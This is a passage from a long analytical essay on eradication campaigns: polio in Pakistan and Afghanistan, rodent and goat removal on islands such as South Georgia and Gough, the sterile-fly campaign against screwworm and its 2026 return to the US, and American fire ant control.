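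Vaccine refusal in one area can undo progress far away. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine sterilised girls. The suspension in Kano lasted almost a year. Polio spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it.

In 2011 the CIA recruited Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town of Abbottabad, hoping to obtain DNA from the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. The drive did not involve polio vaccine, but after newspapers exposed it that July, the Pakistani Taliban used it to portray vaccinators as spies.

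The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared vaccination rates among children born before and after the disclosure. Rates fell further in districts with more support for Islamist parties, by 12% to 20% for each standard deviation of that support. This is good evidence that the operation and the propaganda that followed reduced vaccination, although the comparison cannot separate their effects. In 2014 the White House said the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover.

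Militant leaders in North and South Waziristan, near the Afghan border, banned polio vaccination in 2012 and demanded an end to American drone strikes. Pakistan's cases rose from 58 that year to 306 in 2014. Cases fell to 54 in 2015, after an army offensive drove many families out of the area and vaccinators could reach those families. Attackers in Pakistan have killed more than 200 vaccinators and police officers guarding them since the 1990s. Five of the country's first six cases in 2026 were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the province that now includes Waziristan. Insecurity there still prevents vaccinators from reaching some children.

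In 2018, the Taliban stopped house-to-house vaccination in the areas of Afghanistan they controlled. They allowed it to resume in some places after taking power in 2021, but later moved vaccination to mosques and other fixed sites. Families have to bring their children to these sites, and vaccinators cannot easily tell who is missing. KabulNow (2026) reports that the WHO urged the authorities early in 2026 to explore house-to-house methods again.

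Afghan officials attribute the 2026 increase in cases to the many refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Experts cited by Zarin TV (2026) consider the end of house-to-house vaccination a key factor. These explanations are compatible, since returning families may bring the virus or add unvaccinated children to crowded settlements. But Pakistan had only six known cases in the same period, so imported infections alone seem unlikely to explain Afghanistan's 42 cases. Returning children would also be less likely to spread the virus if vaccinators could visit them at home.

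### Whether to settle for control

Some supporters of smallpox eradication have doubted that polio should be next. In 2006 Isao Arita, Frank Fenner and a colleague argued that eradicating polio was unrealistic and that countries should aim to control it instead. Arita had headed the WHO's smallpox unit, and Fenner had chaired the commission that certified smallpox eradication. The polio campaign has since missed several more deadlines. By 2025 it had cost $22 billion, and the monitoring board warned that the campaign's traditional methods were producing diminishing returns. *The challenging concept of eradication* (Caplan and Mamo, 2024) uses polio to argue that the simple goal of zero leads to long, complex campaigns that can exhaust the commitment of funders, health workers and governments.

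In 2007, Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens used an economic model to answer the case for controlling polio instead of eradicating it. They found that cheap control would leave very large numbers of children paralysed, while control strict enough to keep cases low would cost more over 20 years than finishing eradication. Later warnings that abandoning the campaign could lead to 200,000 cases a year are based on similar projections. The number is uncertain, but malaria's many resurgences make a large increase plausible.

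In the model, control cost more than an eradication campaign that succeeded soon. After almost 20 more years of spending, that comparison is less favourable to eradication, and neither more money nor a better vaccine guarantees access to children in southern Afghanistan. The argument against reducing vaccination is therefore stronger than the argument that the present campaign will eradicate polio. GPEI also has less money to attempt eradication, because its 2026 budget was cut by 30%, according to EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan*.

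Control would also leave countries with a difficult choice between vaccines. If they kept using the oral vaccine, it would keep starting outbreaks where coverage was poor. The injected vaccine cannot start outbreaks, and wealthy countries rely on it successfully, but it would not stop the virus from spreading silently and paralysing children whom vaccinators had missed. Poorer countries would also have to pay for injections that cost more and require trained staff.

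Countries could not stop vaccinating as soon as wild type 1 was eradicated. A few people with weak immune systems excrete vaccine-derived virus for years, and one British man did so for about 28. Laboratories and vaccine factories also hold live virus that could escape. GPEI therefore expects countries to continue with the injected vaccine for at least ten years after they stop using the oral one. Stopping the oral vaccine would mean withdrawing its remaining types, 1 and 3, which would risk outbreaks like those that followed the withdrawal of type 2.

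## Rodents and goats on islands

Conservationists have removed rats, mice, goats and cats from hundreds of islands. People had brought these animals as stowaways or livestock, and many native birds had no defence against them. Islands make up about 5% of the world's land area but account for 61% of extinctions since the 1500s. The sea helps these campaigns by keeping most newcomers off remote islands, whereas travellers can carry polio back into any country that has cleared it.

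### The global record

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*, collected records of 1,550 attempts to remove an invasive vertebrate from a whole island. The attempts took place on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. The published success rate of 88% is based on 1,081 successes and 146 failures.

An attempt counts as a success if managers declared the species absent from the entire island. The 88% figure excludes attempts that a team abandoned partway and those where the species later came back from outside. The last column below shows how the rates change if reinvaded islands count as failures.

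| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded, then reinvaded | Published success rate | Rate counting reinvasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 135 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 7 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 4 | 92% | 90% |
| All species | 1,081 | 146 | 167 | 88% | 78% |

The published rate better measures whether a method can kill every animal, while the lower rate better measures whether islands stay clear. The two rates differ most for rats, which can swim between islands and stow away on boats. Goats rarely return unless someone brings them. Managers can't always tell newcomers from the descendants of survivors, so some reported reinvasions may have been failed eradications.

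Unreported failures probably inflate the published success rate. Spatz and colleagues acknowledge that conservationists under-report failures, but expect the general success rates to hold. If half of all failures never reached the database, the true number of failures would be 292, and the success rate would be 79% rather than the published 88%.

Most of the islands were also fairly easy to clear. The median island cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares, and nine in ten of the islands were uninhabited. On inhabited islands, the success rate across all species was 82%.

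### How a rodent operation works

Rodent teams treat the whole island at once, even where nobody has seen a rat, whereas smallpox workers concentrated on the places where they found cases. If rodent teams cleared only half an island, rats from the other half would move in. Nearly all successful rat eradications have relied on poison, because nobody could trap every rat on a large island before the survivors bred.

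The margin for error is tiny. If an island has 100,000 mice and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of surviving, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. For a 95% chance of killing them all, each mouse's chance of surviving has to be below about one in two million.

In cool climates, teams normally spread the bait in winter, when rodent numbers are low. Natural food is scarce then, so the animals are more likely to eat something unfamiliar. Few are breeding, so there are fewer unweaned young, which do not eat bait and may leave the nest after the bait is gone.

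The bait is usually a cereal pellet containing brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting. One feed is normally enough to kill a rat, but symptoms take days to appear, which is too late for the rat to link them to the bait and stop eating it.

Helicopters spread the pellets from a bucket with a spinner that throws them out in a wide strip, and pilots follow parallel lines by satellite navigation. Adjacent strips normally overlap by half, so every point receives bait on two passes. If a pilot missed one pass, the strips on either side would still meet. Pilots make extra passes along the coast and over cliffs, where pellets roll downhill, and people place bait by hand inside buildings.

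The largest gap the team can safely leave depends on how far the animals travel. A rat might cross a narrow gap in one night, but a mouse's whole home range could fit inside it.

The usual advice is to apply the bait twice. On an island with 100,000 mice, if the first application misses one mouse in 1,000, about 100 survive. If the second misses one in 1,000 of those, there is about a 90% chance that none are left. This calculation assumes that mice that survive the first application are no more likely than others to survive the second. A second application can reach a young mouse that was still in its nest during the first, but it will not kill a mouse that avoids the cereal used as bait.

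Managers then wait for up to two years before announcing the result, so that any survivors can breed to detectable numbers.

### South Georgia

South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is the largest island ever cleared of rodents. It is 170 kilometres long and covers 3,500 square kilometres (Martin and Richardson, 2017, *Rodent eradication scaled up*), more than half of it under permanent ice and snow. Rats and mice, which had arrived on sealing and whaling ships, occupied 1,068 square kilometres, more than eight times the area of Macquarie Island, the previous record.

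No team could bait all of South Georgia's ice-free land in one season. But glaciers that reach the sea divide that land into separate areas, and rodents cannot cross the ice. The South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small charity, could therefore clear some areas completely and return two years later for others, without rats moving back into the cleared areas. The glaciers were retreating quickly, so a long delay would have let the separate populations merge.

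According to Tony Martin, who led the project, the three phases covered 128 square kilometres in 2011, 580 in 2013 and 360 in 2015. The first phase was a trial that used up the charity's money. While the team raised more, they could check whether any rats had survived and whether the birds were recovering. A storm damaged two of the three helicopters just before baiting began in 2015, one of them beyond repair.

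The team departed from the usual method by starting in late summer, because deep winter snow could have kept rodents from the bait, and by treating each area only once, because a repeat treatment was impractical on that scale. Martin and Richardson think this worked partly because few other animals ate much of the bait and uneaten pellets stayed potent for weeks. A rodent that missed the bait on the first night could still find it later.

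Rats collected far more bait pellets than they ate. In the abandoned whaling stations, so many pellets disappeared that whole buildings looked as if the hand-baiters had missed them, until people found hoards in drawers and under floors. The team then laid out counted piles of pellets, and no animal took any.

The poison also killed birds. Researchers tracked South Georgia pintails, a native duck, with radio transmitters, and 13 of the 21 transmitters they later found were on dead birds. The ducks and other affected species seem to have recovered within a few years, and pipits soon began nesting in areas where rats had eaten their young.

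Martin puts the cost at £7.5 million, or about £70 per hectare. The territory's government (GSGSSI) says in *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice* that the charity and its American affiliate raised £10 million for the project.

More than two years after the last baiting, a team spent six months using three trained dogs and over 4,600 devices, such as chewsticks and tracking tunnels, to look for surviving rodents. The team found none, and the charity declared the island rodent-free in May 2018.

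The one alarm had come long after the first phase, when staff found a single rat's tracks in fresh snow at the island's main base, within days of two ships unloading there. They quickly spread bait around the base and saw no further sign of the rat. It had probably come ashore from one of the ships, and dogs now inspect vessels and cargo for rats.

### Failed first attempts

Attempts to eradicate rodents fail more often on tropical islands. Land crabs eat the bait unharmed, rats can breed all year, and fruit and coconuts give the rats other food.

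Climate does not explain all the differences, however. *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands* (Weiss, Brescia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 85 attempts on 77 islands, counting an attempt as a success if a search at least two years later found no rodents. The success rate was 90% in New Caledonia and Wallis but only 56% in French Polynesia, although all three territories are in the tropics. The islands in New Caledonia and Wallis were mostly smaller than 60 hectares, while teams in French Polynesia worked on larger ones.

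Islands where a team failed to eradicate rodents and then tried again offer a better comparison, because their size and terrain stay the same. *Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure* (Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues, 2021) identified 17 such islands, with 35 attempts between them. Teams eventually cleared 14 of the islands, 12 on the second attempt and two on the third.

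Every failed attempt involved an operational fault, such as poor planning, inferior bait or gaps in coverage. Poor implementation left gaps in bait coverage in 17 of the failed attempts but only one of the successful ones. Some gaps were deliberate, because regulations kept bait away from the shore. Other teams used bait with a bitter additive that protects children and pets but may also have deterred rats. Attempts with methods close to today's best practice succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 19% for the rest.

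These results suggest that most failures were avoidable, but some successful attempts had faults as well. On Desecheo, off Puerto Rico, the weather was also drier during the second attempt, which may have helped. However, teams on two other islands succeeded in worse conditions than when they first failed. Between them, the reviewers had worked on most of the projects they were judging, which gave them access to unpublished records but meant they were partly explaining their own failures. The sample includes only islands where someone thought a further attempt worthwhile, so it may exaggerate the chances of success elsewhere.

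### The mice that survived on Gough Island

Operational faults are a less satisfying explanation for the failure on Gough, a volcanic island in the South Atlantic where mice eat seabird chicks. Nearly every attempt to eradicate mice from an island since 2007 had succeeded. A team led by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British charity, baited Gough between June and August 2021 in broadly the recommended way. Three months after the team left, a camera trap filmed one mouse (RSPB, 2022), and there were others on the island.

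A similar operation failed on Midway Atoll, in the Hawaiian archipelago, in 2023. Later that year, specialists from seven countries met to compare the two failures. In *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024) report that they could not identify a single cause for either, but found support for two explanations.

Some mice on Gough may have survived because they could not get enough bait. The planners had expected other animals to eat very little of it, but slugs ate so much in the lowlands that the team added a third application there, at a higher rate. Mice are also harder to poison than rats. They nibble at food and move on, and they need more brodifacoum for their body weight, so bait has to remain available for longer.

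The other explanation is that some mice had enough bait but preferred other food. On both islands mice had learned to eat seabirds, and some may have ignored cereal pellets when meat was available. The first application would also have left more natural food for each survivor, making the later bait less tempting. If so, spreading more of the same bait would not solve the problem, and the next team may need pellets with protein.

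An independent review judged the most likely explanation to be too little bait and too many competitors for it, according to RSPB's *Island Restoration News* (2024). The review considered gaps in bait coverage and alternative food somewhat less likely. Bad weather had interrupted the first application, and some pilots may have kept flying after their buckets were empty. A panel of New Zealand experts who checked the review did not fully agree with it and found no definitive answer either.

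Genetic tests on mice from the southern half of Gough suggest that they descend from extremely few survivors. Nobody has sampled the rugged northern half, where more mice could have survived.

Researchers also tested 20 mice for brodifacoum. All the larger ones, which they presumed had lived through the operation, contained some. Those mice had probably eaten bait, although they could have absorbed the poison by eating slugs, which contained traces of it. Two had surprisingly high levels and may have been either about to die or unusually tolerant. If mice survived because they were tolerant, killing their descendants may require a stronger poison. DDT spraying similarly left behind the mosquitoes it could not kill.

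The operation did help the birds, though the benefit will fade as the mice multiply. In one season after the baiting, 75.5% of Tristan albatross breeding attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 30.2% over the previous 20 years.

### One rat on an empty island

The few rodents that survive an eradication campaign can be hard to hunt down, as an experiment in New Zealand showed. The ecologist James Russell and his colleagues fitted a male Norway rat with a radio collar and released it on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. They described the results in *Nature* in 2005.

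The rat explored the island and avoided the researchers' traps, then swam 400 metres across open water to another rat-free island. The researchers caught it after 18 weeks, in a trap baited with penguin meat.

In a crowded population, hungry rats compete for food, and many will enter a trap to get it. A lone rat on an island has plenty of food and little reason to take the risk. Russell's team concluded that the methods normally used against dense populations are unlikely to work on a few individuals. The experiment involved only one rat, so 18 weeks may not be typical. Still, the result helps explain why rodent teams try so hard to kill every animal with the initial baiting, and why they take a single set of tracks beside a jetty seriously.

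### Goats that lead hunters to other goats

The last goats on an island are easier to find because goats seek company. Hunters catch one, fit it with a radio collar and release it. This animal, which they call a Judas goat, joins other goats. The hunters follow the signal, shoot its companions and leave it to find more.

The Galápagos campaign used this method on a large scale. Marksmen in helicopters and hunters on the ground killed most of the goats on Santiago and northern Isabela, then hundreds of collared goats helped them find the rest. Veterinarians sterilised the collared goats and gave some of the females hormone implants that kept them in heat for months, which attracted males hiding from the hunters.

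A Judas goat shortens the search for the last few animals. In the earlier example, a hunter searching alone needed an average of 1,000 days to find the last goat. If a collared goat has a one-in-20 chance of joining that goat each day, the average falls to 20 days. The collars also help show that an island is clear. When several Judas goats have roamed for months and met only one another, it is unlikely that many others remain. Because Judas goats are sterile, managers can leave some alive for continued monitoring.

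Collared goats cannot help hunters find goats that avoid company. They work best after hunters have removed most of the herd, because before then they would mainly lead hunters to goats that were already easy to find.

### Marion Island

The next large test is Marion, a South African island of about 30,000 hectares in the southern Indian Ocean. Mice there attack albatross chicks and, according to the Mouse-Free Marion Project's *Annual Progress Report*, threaten 19 of the island's 29 breeding bird species. Marion has no glaciers to divide it into separate areas, so a team would have to bait the whole island in one operation.

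The South Georgia team baited almost twice Marion's area in 2013, but mice lived on only 49 square kilometres of that land, about a sixth of Marion's area. Marion's mice also eat seabirds, as those on Gough and Midway did, so the bait that failed there might fail on Marion too.

The project first planned to bait the island in the winter of 2023, then postponed to 2024 to allow more time for fundraising and planning, but missed that date too. In 2025 researchers ran trials on a nine-hectare plot, and African BirdLife's *Saving Marion Island's seabirds* (2026) reports that an aerial baiting trial is scheduled for 2027. The full operation is therefore unlikely to begin before 2028.

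Researchers began working continuously on Marion in 2022 to answer questions about the baiting plan. The most recent team went home in May 2026. In July the Mouse-Free Marion Project (2026) said it had delayed sending the next team until the island had a secure fuel supply.

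## Screwworm: cleared from North America, then back in 2026

Campaigns against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, have released hundreds of millions of sterile flies a week. Between the 1950s and 2006, the campaigns cleared the screwworm from the United States, Mexico and Central America. It has since spread back north through Central America and Mexico, and it reached Texas in June 2026.

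A female screwworm lays a few hundred eggs at the edge of a wound, which can be as small as a tick bite or the navel of a newborn calf. The larvae burrow into the flesh and feed for about a week, then drop to the ground, turn into pupae in the soil and emerge as adult flies. In warm weather the cycle takes about three weeks. The growing wound attracts more females, and an untreated animal often dies. University of Arizona Cooperative Extension (2025) puts the economic damage in the southern United States in the 1950s and early 1960s at $50 million to $100 million.

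Ranchers could treat wounded cattle, but nobody could inspect every deer, so wildlife was a reservoir. The fly was vulnerable because females usually mate only once.

### Sterile males

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), wanted females to use their single mating on sterile males, so that their eggs would never hatch. Klassen and Curtis (2005), in *History of the Sterile Insect Technique*, record that in the 1930s and 1940s A. S. Serebrovskii in Moscow and F. L. Vanderplank in what is now Tanzania independently thought of releasing insects to spread sterility.

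The difficulty was to sterilise males without making them too weak to mate, and radiation turned out to work. *Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males* (Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling, 1955) describes how Knipling visited a laboratory in Kerrville, Texas, in 1947 and proposed experiments with sterilised males. The technique took about 20 years to develop, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling*, an account by Knipling's child.

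Factory workers rear the larvae on an artificial diet and expose the pupae to gamma rays, which damage the chromosomes in the males' sperm. As FAO explains, this sperm can still fertilise an egg, but the embryo soon dies. Aircraft then scatter the sterile flies over the infested area. The males look for females themselves, so campaign staff do not need to know where the females are.

The method is easier to analyse if females mate only once, but it does not require this. When females mate several times, many of their eggs still fail if the sterile sperm compete well. *Genetic Control*, a chapter on cotton pests, notes that California has used sterile flies to protect its fruit industry from the Mexican fruit fly.

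### Knipling's arithmetic

Knipling (1955), in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, set out the potential and limits of releasing sterile males. Suppose there are a million wild females and a million wild males, and each female that mates with a fertile male leaves five daughters that survive to breed. If aircraft release nine million sterile males, only one male in ten is fertile, so about 100,000 females mate successfully and leave 500,000 daughters.

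In general, if P is the number of wild females, S the number of sterile males and λ the growth per generation without any releases, the number of females in the next generation is

λP × P / (P + S).

The table shows what happens if the campaign releases nine million sterile males in every generation. The figures follow an example in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes*, except for the last column, which shows what would happen if a poison killed 90% of the flies in each generation instead.

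| Generation | Wild females, with sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Matings that are fertile | Wild females, with 90% killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 3 | 132,000 | 68 | 1.4% | 250,000 |
| 4 | 9,500 | about 950 | 0.1% | 125,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | almost none | 62,500 |
| 6 | 0 | | | 31,250 |

Both methods halve the population in the first generation, because both prevent 90% of the females from breeding and the rest multiply fivefold. The poison keeps halving it and takes about 20 generations to reduce a million females to one. The sterile males take five, because the same nine million compete with fewer wild males each generation. At three weeks per generation, the poison takes about 14 months and the sterile males about 15 weeks.

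Sterile releases become more effective as wild flies become scarce, unlike goat hunting, which yields fewer kills as the goats thin out. A female fly in a sparse population is unlikely to find a fertile mate, so the releases create an artificial Allee effect, like the one that kills off small gypsy moth colonies.

The method fails if the campaign releases too few sterile males at the start. The population shrinks only if λP / (P + S) is below 1, so S must exceed (λ − 1)P. For a million females that multiply fivefold, the campaign needs more than four million sterile males. If it releases three million each generation, a quarter of the first matings are fertile, the population grows to 1.25 million females and then 1.84 million, and the shortfall of sterile males widens. If it releases five million each generation, the population falls to 833,000, then 595,000, and the decline accelerates.

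Slow-breeding insects require far fewer sterile males. In a calculus exercise from Northern Kentucky University, 10,000 females multiply only 1.1-fold. Just over 1,000 sterile males would make that population shrink, so the 900 in the exercise are slightly too few.

FAO recommends at least ten sterile screwworms for every wild one, well above the four in this example. Irradiated males compete poorly with wild ones, and if each were only 40% as likely to win a mate, a campaign would need ten to match four wild males. Aircraft also spread them unevenly. A campaign needs fewer sterile males if other methods or cold weather kill wild flies first. If a hard winter killed 90% of the million females, the minimum would fall from four million sterile males to 400,000.

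### From Curaçao to the Mexican border

In 1951 researchers began releasing sterile flies on Sanibel Island, a few kilometres off Florida. The wild population fell, but females that had already mated kept arriving from the mainland. *Genetic Control* lists immigration by fertile females among the problems any such programme has to consider.

Curaçao, about 65 kilometres off Venezuela, was a better test. In 1954 aircraft released about 400 sterile males per square mile each week. Researchers kept wounded goats in pens, collected the eggs that flies laid on them and counted how many batches failed to hatch. They could then judge how well the releases were working without counting the flies. If 80% of batches are infertile, there are four sterile matings for every fertile one, which is just enough to stop growth in a population that would otherwise multiply fivefold each generation. The screwworm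 disappeared from the island within months.

The USDA then moved to Florida, where a factory at Sebring produced 75 million sterile flies a week, according to Axon Comunicacion (2026). The cold winter of 1957–58 helped by killing flies across much of the region before the main releases began. By 1960 the south-eastern states were clear.

Releases of sterile males in Texas and the south-west began in 1962, and the USDA declared the fly eradicated from the United States in 1966. But flies kept arriving from Mexico, and the USDA had to keep releasing sterile males along a 3,100-kilometre border, so this did not meet Bomford and O'Brien's definition of eradication. In 1972 the United States had more than 95,000 cases. Mild, wet weather had favoured the fly, and entomologists suspected that the factory strain had become worse at mating. Many ranchers had also stopped checking their animals closely.

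### A barrier in Panama

After 1972 the United States and Mexico together pushed the fly south. A new factory in the Mexican state of Chiapas could make about 500 million sterile flies a week. The last locally acquired US case of that period was in 1982. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991, and the Central American countries followed one by one. By 2006 the only barrier was in eastern Panama, where a US–Panamanian commission, COPEG, still breeds and releases sterile flies.

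The campaign went that far partly because of geography. A barrier 100 kilometres deep along the US–Mexico border would cover about 310,000 square kilometres. At the Colombian border, Panama's two coasts are less than 200 kilometres apart in a straight line, so a barrier of the same depth would cover less than 20,000 square kilometres, with the sea protecting both ends. Much of that land, the Darién Gap, was roadless forest with few cattle for the fly to infest.

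The fly remained common in South America, so releases had to continue indefinitely, but they could be small. Suppose 1,000 unmated females and 1,000 males enter the barrier in each generation, and aircraft keep 100,000 sterile males there. Only about 1% of matings are fertile, so the newcomers produce about 50 daughters instead of 5,000. The wild population settles at about 1,055 females in each generation.

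In the same model, a barrier can fail suddenly. With 100,000 sterile males, it holds as long as fewer than about 5,600 unmated females arrive per generation. Above that number, the sterile males can no longer contain the wild flies, which multiply faster as they become more common. If the arriving females have already mated with fertile males, the limit is about 1,100. Both limits fall in proportion if the number or quality of sterile males drops. An infested cow on a truck could also pass through the barrier and drop hundreds of larvae on the other side.

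For years the Panama factory needed to make only about 20 million flies a week, and the barrier cost roughly $15 million a year. The commission could also deal with small outbreaks elsewhere. In 2016 the fly appeared in the Florida Keys, where it killed more than 130 Key deer, an endangered subspecies. Teams released sterile flies and ended the outbreak within about six months.

### The return north

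Panama typically recorded about 25 cases a year, but in 2023 it recorded more than 6,500. Bradshaw (2026), in *What to know about the outbreak of flesh-eating flies in Texas*, dates the renewed spread to 2022. The fly then moved through every country in Central America and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. Mexico confirmed 9,574 cases over the next year (Annelli, 2025, *New World Screwworm in Mexico*).

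According to 3tres3's *U.S. updates efforts to protect against New World screwworm* (2025), the USDA suspended imports of live cattle, horses and bison across the southern border on 11 May 2025, when the nearest cases were about 700 miles away. The ban could slow the fly's arrival but not reduce its numbers in Mexico. Oklahoma State University Extension's *New World Screwworm Current Status* reports more than 140,000 animal cases in the region by 12 December 2025. The latest total in CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak* is more than 209,400.

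On 3 June 2026 the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA branch handling the response, confirmed screwworm larvae in the navel of a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. In APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*, a USDA official says all models had predicted the fly's arrival in 2025 and that the government's measures had bought time. By the following week there were five confirmed cases, including a dog in New Mexico, according to Gulf News' *Flesh-eating cattle parasite spreads beyond Texas as new screwworm cases are found*.

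Arizona's first case, also in a dog, followed on 28 October. APHIS's *USDA Confirms New World Screwworm in Arizona* describes the standard response, in which officials draw a 20-kilometre zone around the case, restrict animal movements, set more traps, inspect livestock and release sterile flies. This resembles smallpox containment, but officials cannot list and inspect every deer in the zone the way Indian vaccinators listed every villager.

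By 6 November there were 116 confirmed animal cases in the three states. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* that the total had risen by nearly 55% since 29 October, so about 41 cases were confirmed in just over a week. Better searching may account for some of the rise. The count excludes flies caught in traps and any infested wild animals that nobody found. The USDA listed 60 of the cases as inactive, which means only that the animal no longer needs attention. Other flies may remain nearby.

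The fly kept spreading through November. *New World screwworm confirmed in Tucson-area horse* (Migoya, 2026) reports Arizona's seventh case in three weeks. *More New World screwworm cases are detected in Texas, New Mexico* (Scott, 2026) describes rising cases and livestock restrictions in all three states. Nobody is known to have caught screwworm in the United States during this outbreak, although Central America and Mexico have reported 2,850 human cases.

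### Why the barrier may have failed

Nobody has established what let the fly through. The Washington Examiner's *Flesh-eating maggots called New World screwworm move through Mexico toward US* mentions two possible causes, illegal cattle trading in the early 2020s and deforestation in the Darién Gap. Both are plausible, because smuggled cattle avoid inspection and can carry larvae much further than a fly would travel, and clearing forest for ranches gives the fly more hosts inside the barrier. COVID-19 disruptions may also have weakened inspections, and some entomologists have wondered whether the sterile flies had become less effective.

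Cattle smuggling explains the rapid spread through Central America better than it explains the original breach in Panama. Large numbers of migrants also crossed the Darién Gap in those years, but people are probably minor carriers. The region has reported about 73 animal cases for every human case, and many animal cases go unreported.

American politicians blame the opposing party for the fly's return. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, says the Biden administration neglected the threat and encouraged illicit cattle traffic through its border policies. Democrats blame the Trump administration's cuts to USDA staff in early 2025, according to *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026). Those cuts may have slowed the response, but they cannot have caused the breach, because the fly was already in Mexico. American border policy also had limited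 influence over cattle smuggling between Central American countries, where the fly spread first.

These causes could have acted together. In the barrier model, a moderate rise in arrivals and a moderate fall in the quality of sterile males could cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

### A fifth of the flies needed

Experts cited by Birenbaum estimate that eradicating the fly again would take 500 million to 700 million sterile flies a week. In June 2026 the Panama factory was making about 100 million. APHIS (2026) gave the following position in August:

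| Factory | Status | Planned output per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pacora, Panama | Operating | 100 million |
| Metapa, Mexico | Opened in June 2026, increasing production | 100 million |
| Moore Air Base, Texas | Under construction | 300 million |

The total would be 500 million, the bottom of the experts' range. APHIS's *Stop Screwworm* notes that the original US eradication used the same number. But dvm360 reports that the Texas factory will initially aim for 100 million a week and is not due to be fully operational until November 2027. Until then, Panama and Metapa can together supply at most about 200 million. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that the shortage was still hampering the response.

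If aircraft spread a fifth of the required sterile flies over the whole infested area, sterile males could fall below the break-even ratio everywhere, and the wild population would keep growing. The USDA therefore has to concentrate them. In January 2026 it moved some releases towards the US border, according to Drovers' *Domestic Dispersal Facility Is Ready to Drop Sterile New World Screwworm Flies*. APHIS (2026) says in its November status report that it adjusts the release area to give the United States the most protection. That leaves fewer sterile flies for Central America and southern Mexico, where new flies from a large wild population can move north. Mexico also has no barrier like South Georgia's glaciers to keep flies out of a cleared area.

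The shortage followed from the campaign's success. The Chiapas factory closed in about 2012 because the barrier needed only 20 million flies a week, too few to justify a factory that could make 500 million. Rollins says "everyone took their eye off the ball years ago." According to a Texas Farm Bureau article by Domel, she dated the decline to the 1960s and 1970s, but the Chiapas factory had hardly started work by then. The factory later supplied sterile flies to Libya, where the screwworm had arrived with imported livestock in 1988, and helped eliminate the pest there by 1991.

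Closing the factory saved money while the barrier held. But the US government has now committed $1.3 billion in emergency funding, which would have paid for the Panama barrier for more than 80 years. Replacing the lost capacity also takes time, because it requires a secure factory and a large colony of healthy flies. Ranchers and vets had lost experience too, and few had ever seen an infested animal. The Food and Drug Administration had to issue emergency authorisations for drugs to treat the wounds. Malaria programmes similarly lost staff and funding after their own successes.

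Sid Miller, the Texas agriculture commissioner, has argued that the USDA is focusing on the wrong technology and has called for poisoned bait. Bait could make the sterile flies more effective. If it killed half the wild females before they laid eggs, λ would fall from 5 to 2.5, and the break-even ratio would fall from 4 sterile males per wild male to 1.5. This assumes that the bait would not kill a larger share of the sterile males than of the wild ones.

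Eradication could take many years even with enough sterile flies. Jose Luis Quintero, who coordinates releases in Mexico, says in The Dairy Site's *Mexico races to build plant to fight deadly screwworm pest* that the country's first eradication took 19 years and that officials hope to finish much faster this time.

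## Fire ants and coypu: two mainland campaigns with opposite results

Mainland pests can return to cleared land on their own or in trucks, as the screwworm did. American governments spent two decades treating land against the red imported fire ant, a stinging ant from South America, and ended with far more infested land than they started with. In eastern England, 24 trappers took eight years to remove the coypu, a South American rodent that weighs up to 8 kilograms. Australia's fire ant programme has eradicated eight separate infestations since 2001, but not the largest one, around Brisbane.

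### Fire ants in the American South

Two species of fire ant arrived by ship at Mobile, Alabama, the black one in about 1918 and the red one in the 1930s. Surveys between 1949 and 1953 found that plant nurseries were spreading the ants across the south-east in the soil of the plants they sold. In 1957 Congress began funding a joint programme with the affected states. Those states had called for eradication, but the programme's official objective was to control the ants and contain them within their existing range, according to *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972).

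Crews first spread heptachlor and dieldrin, two insecticides that persist in soil for years. In 1962 they switched to mirex, a slow-acting poison, which they mixed with corncob grit and dropped from aircraft. Worker ants carried the bait back to the nest and fed it to the rest of the colony, including the queen, so less than five grams of mirex per hectare was enough.

The bait killed colonies, but the ants' range kept growing. In 1958 they occupied 13 million hectares (33 million acres) in nine states. TIME's *Fire Ant Fiasco*, apparently published midway through the campaign, put the area at 54 million hectares or more. The US agriculture department's research agency put it at about 130 million hectares (USDA-ARS 2010). The University of Tennessee gives almost 150 million, 11 times the 1958 figure.

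The campaign cost millions of dollars a year but covered only a small part of the range at a time. Crews spread mirex over about 57 million hectares between 1962 and 1978, a total that probably counts some land more than once. That averages 3.5 million hectares a year, or about 7% of the area that TIME reported.

Treating 7% a year could still have worked if cleared land had stayed clear. But Drees (2014), in *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program*, warns that any untreated infestation within miles of a treated area will reinvade it. Fire ants can fly up to 5 kilometres, according to the Australian Government's *Red imported fire ant*. Newly mated queens from outside could therefore reach all of a treated square 10 kilometres across, but only the outer 19% of one 100 kilometres across.

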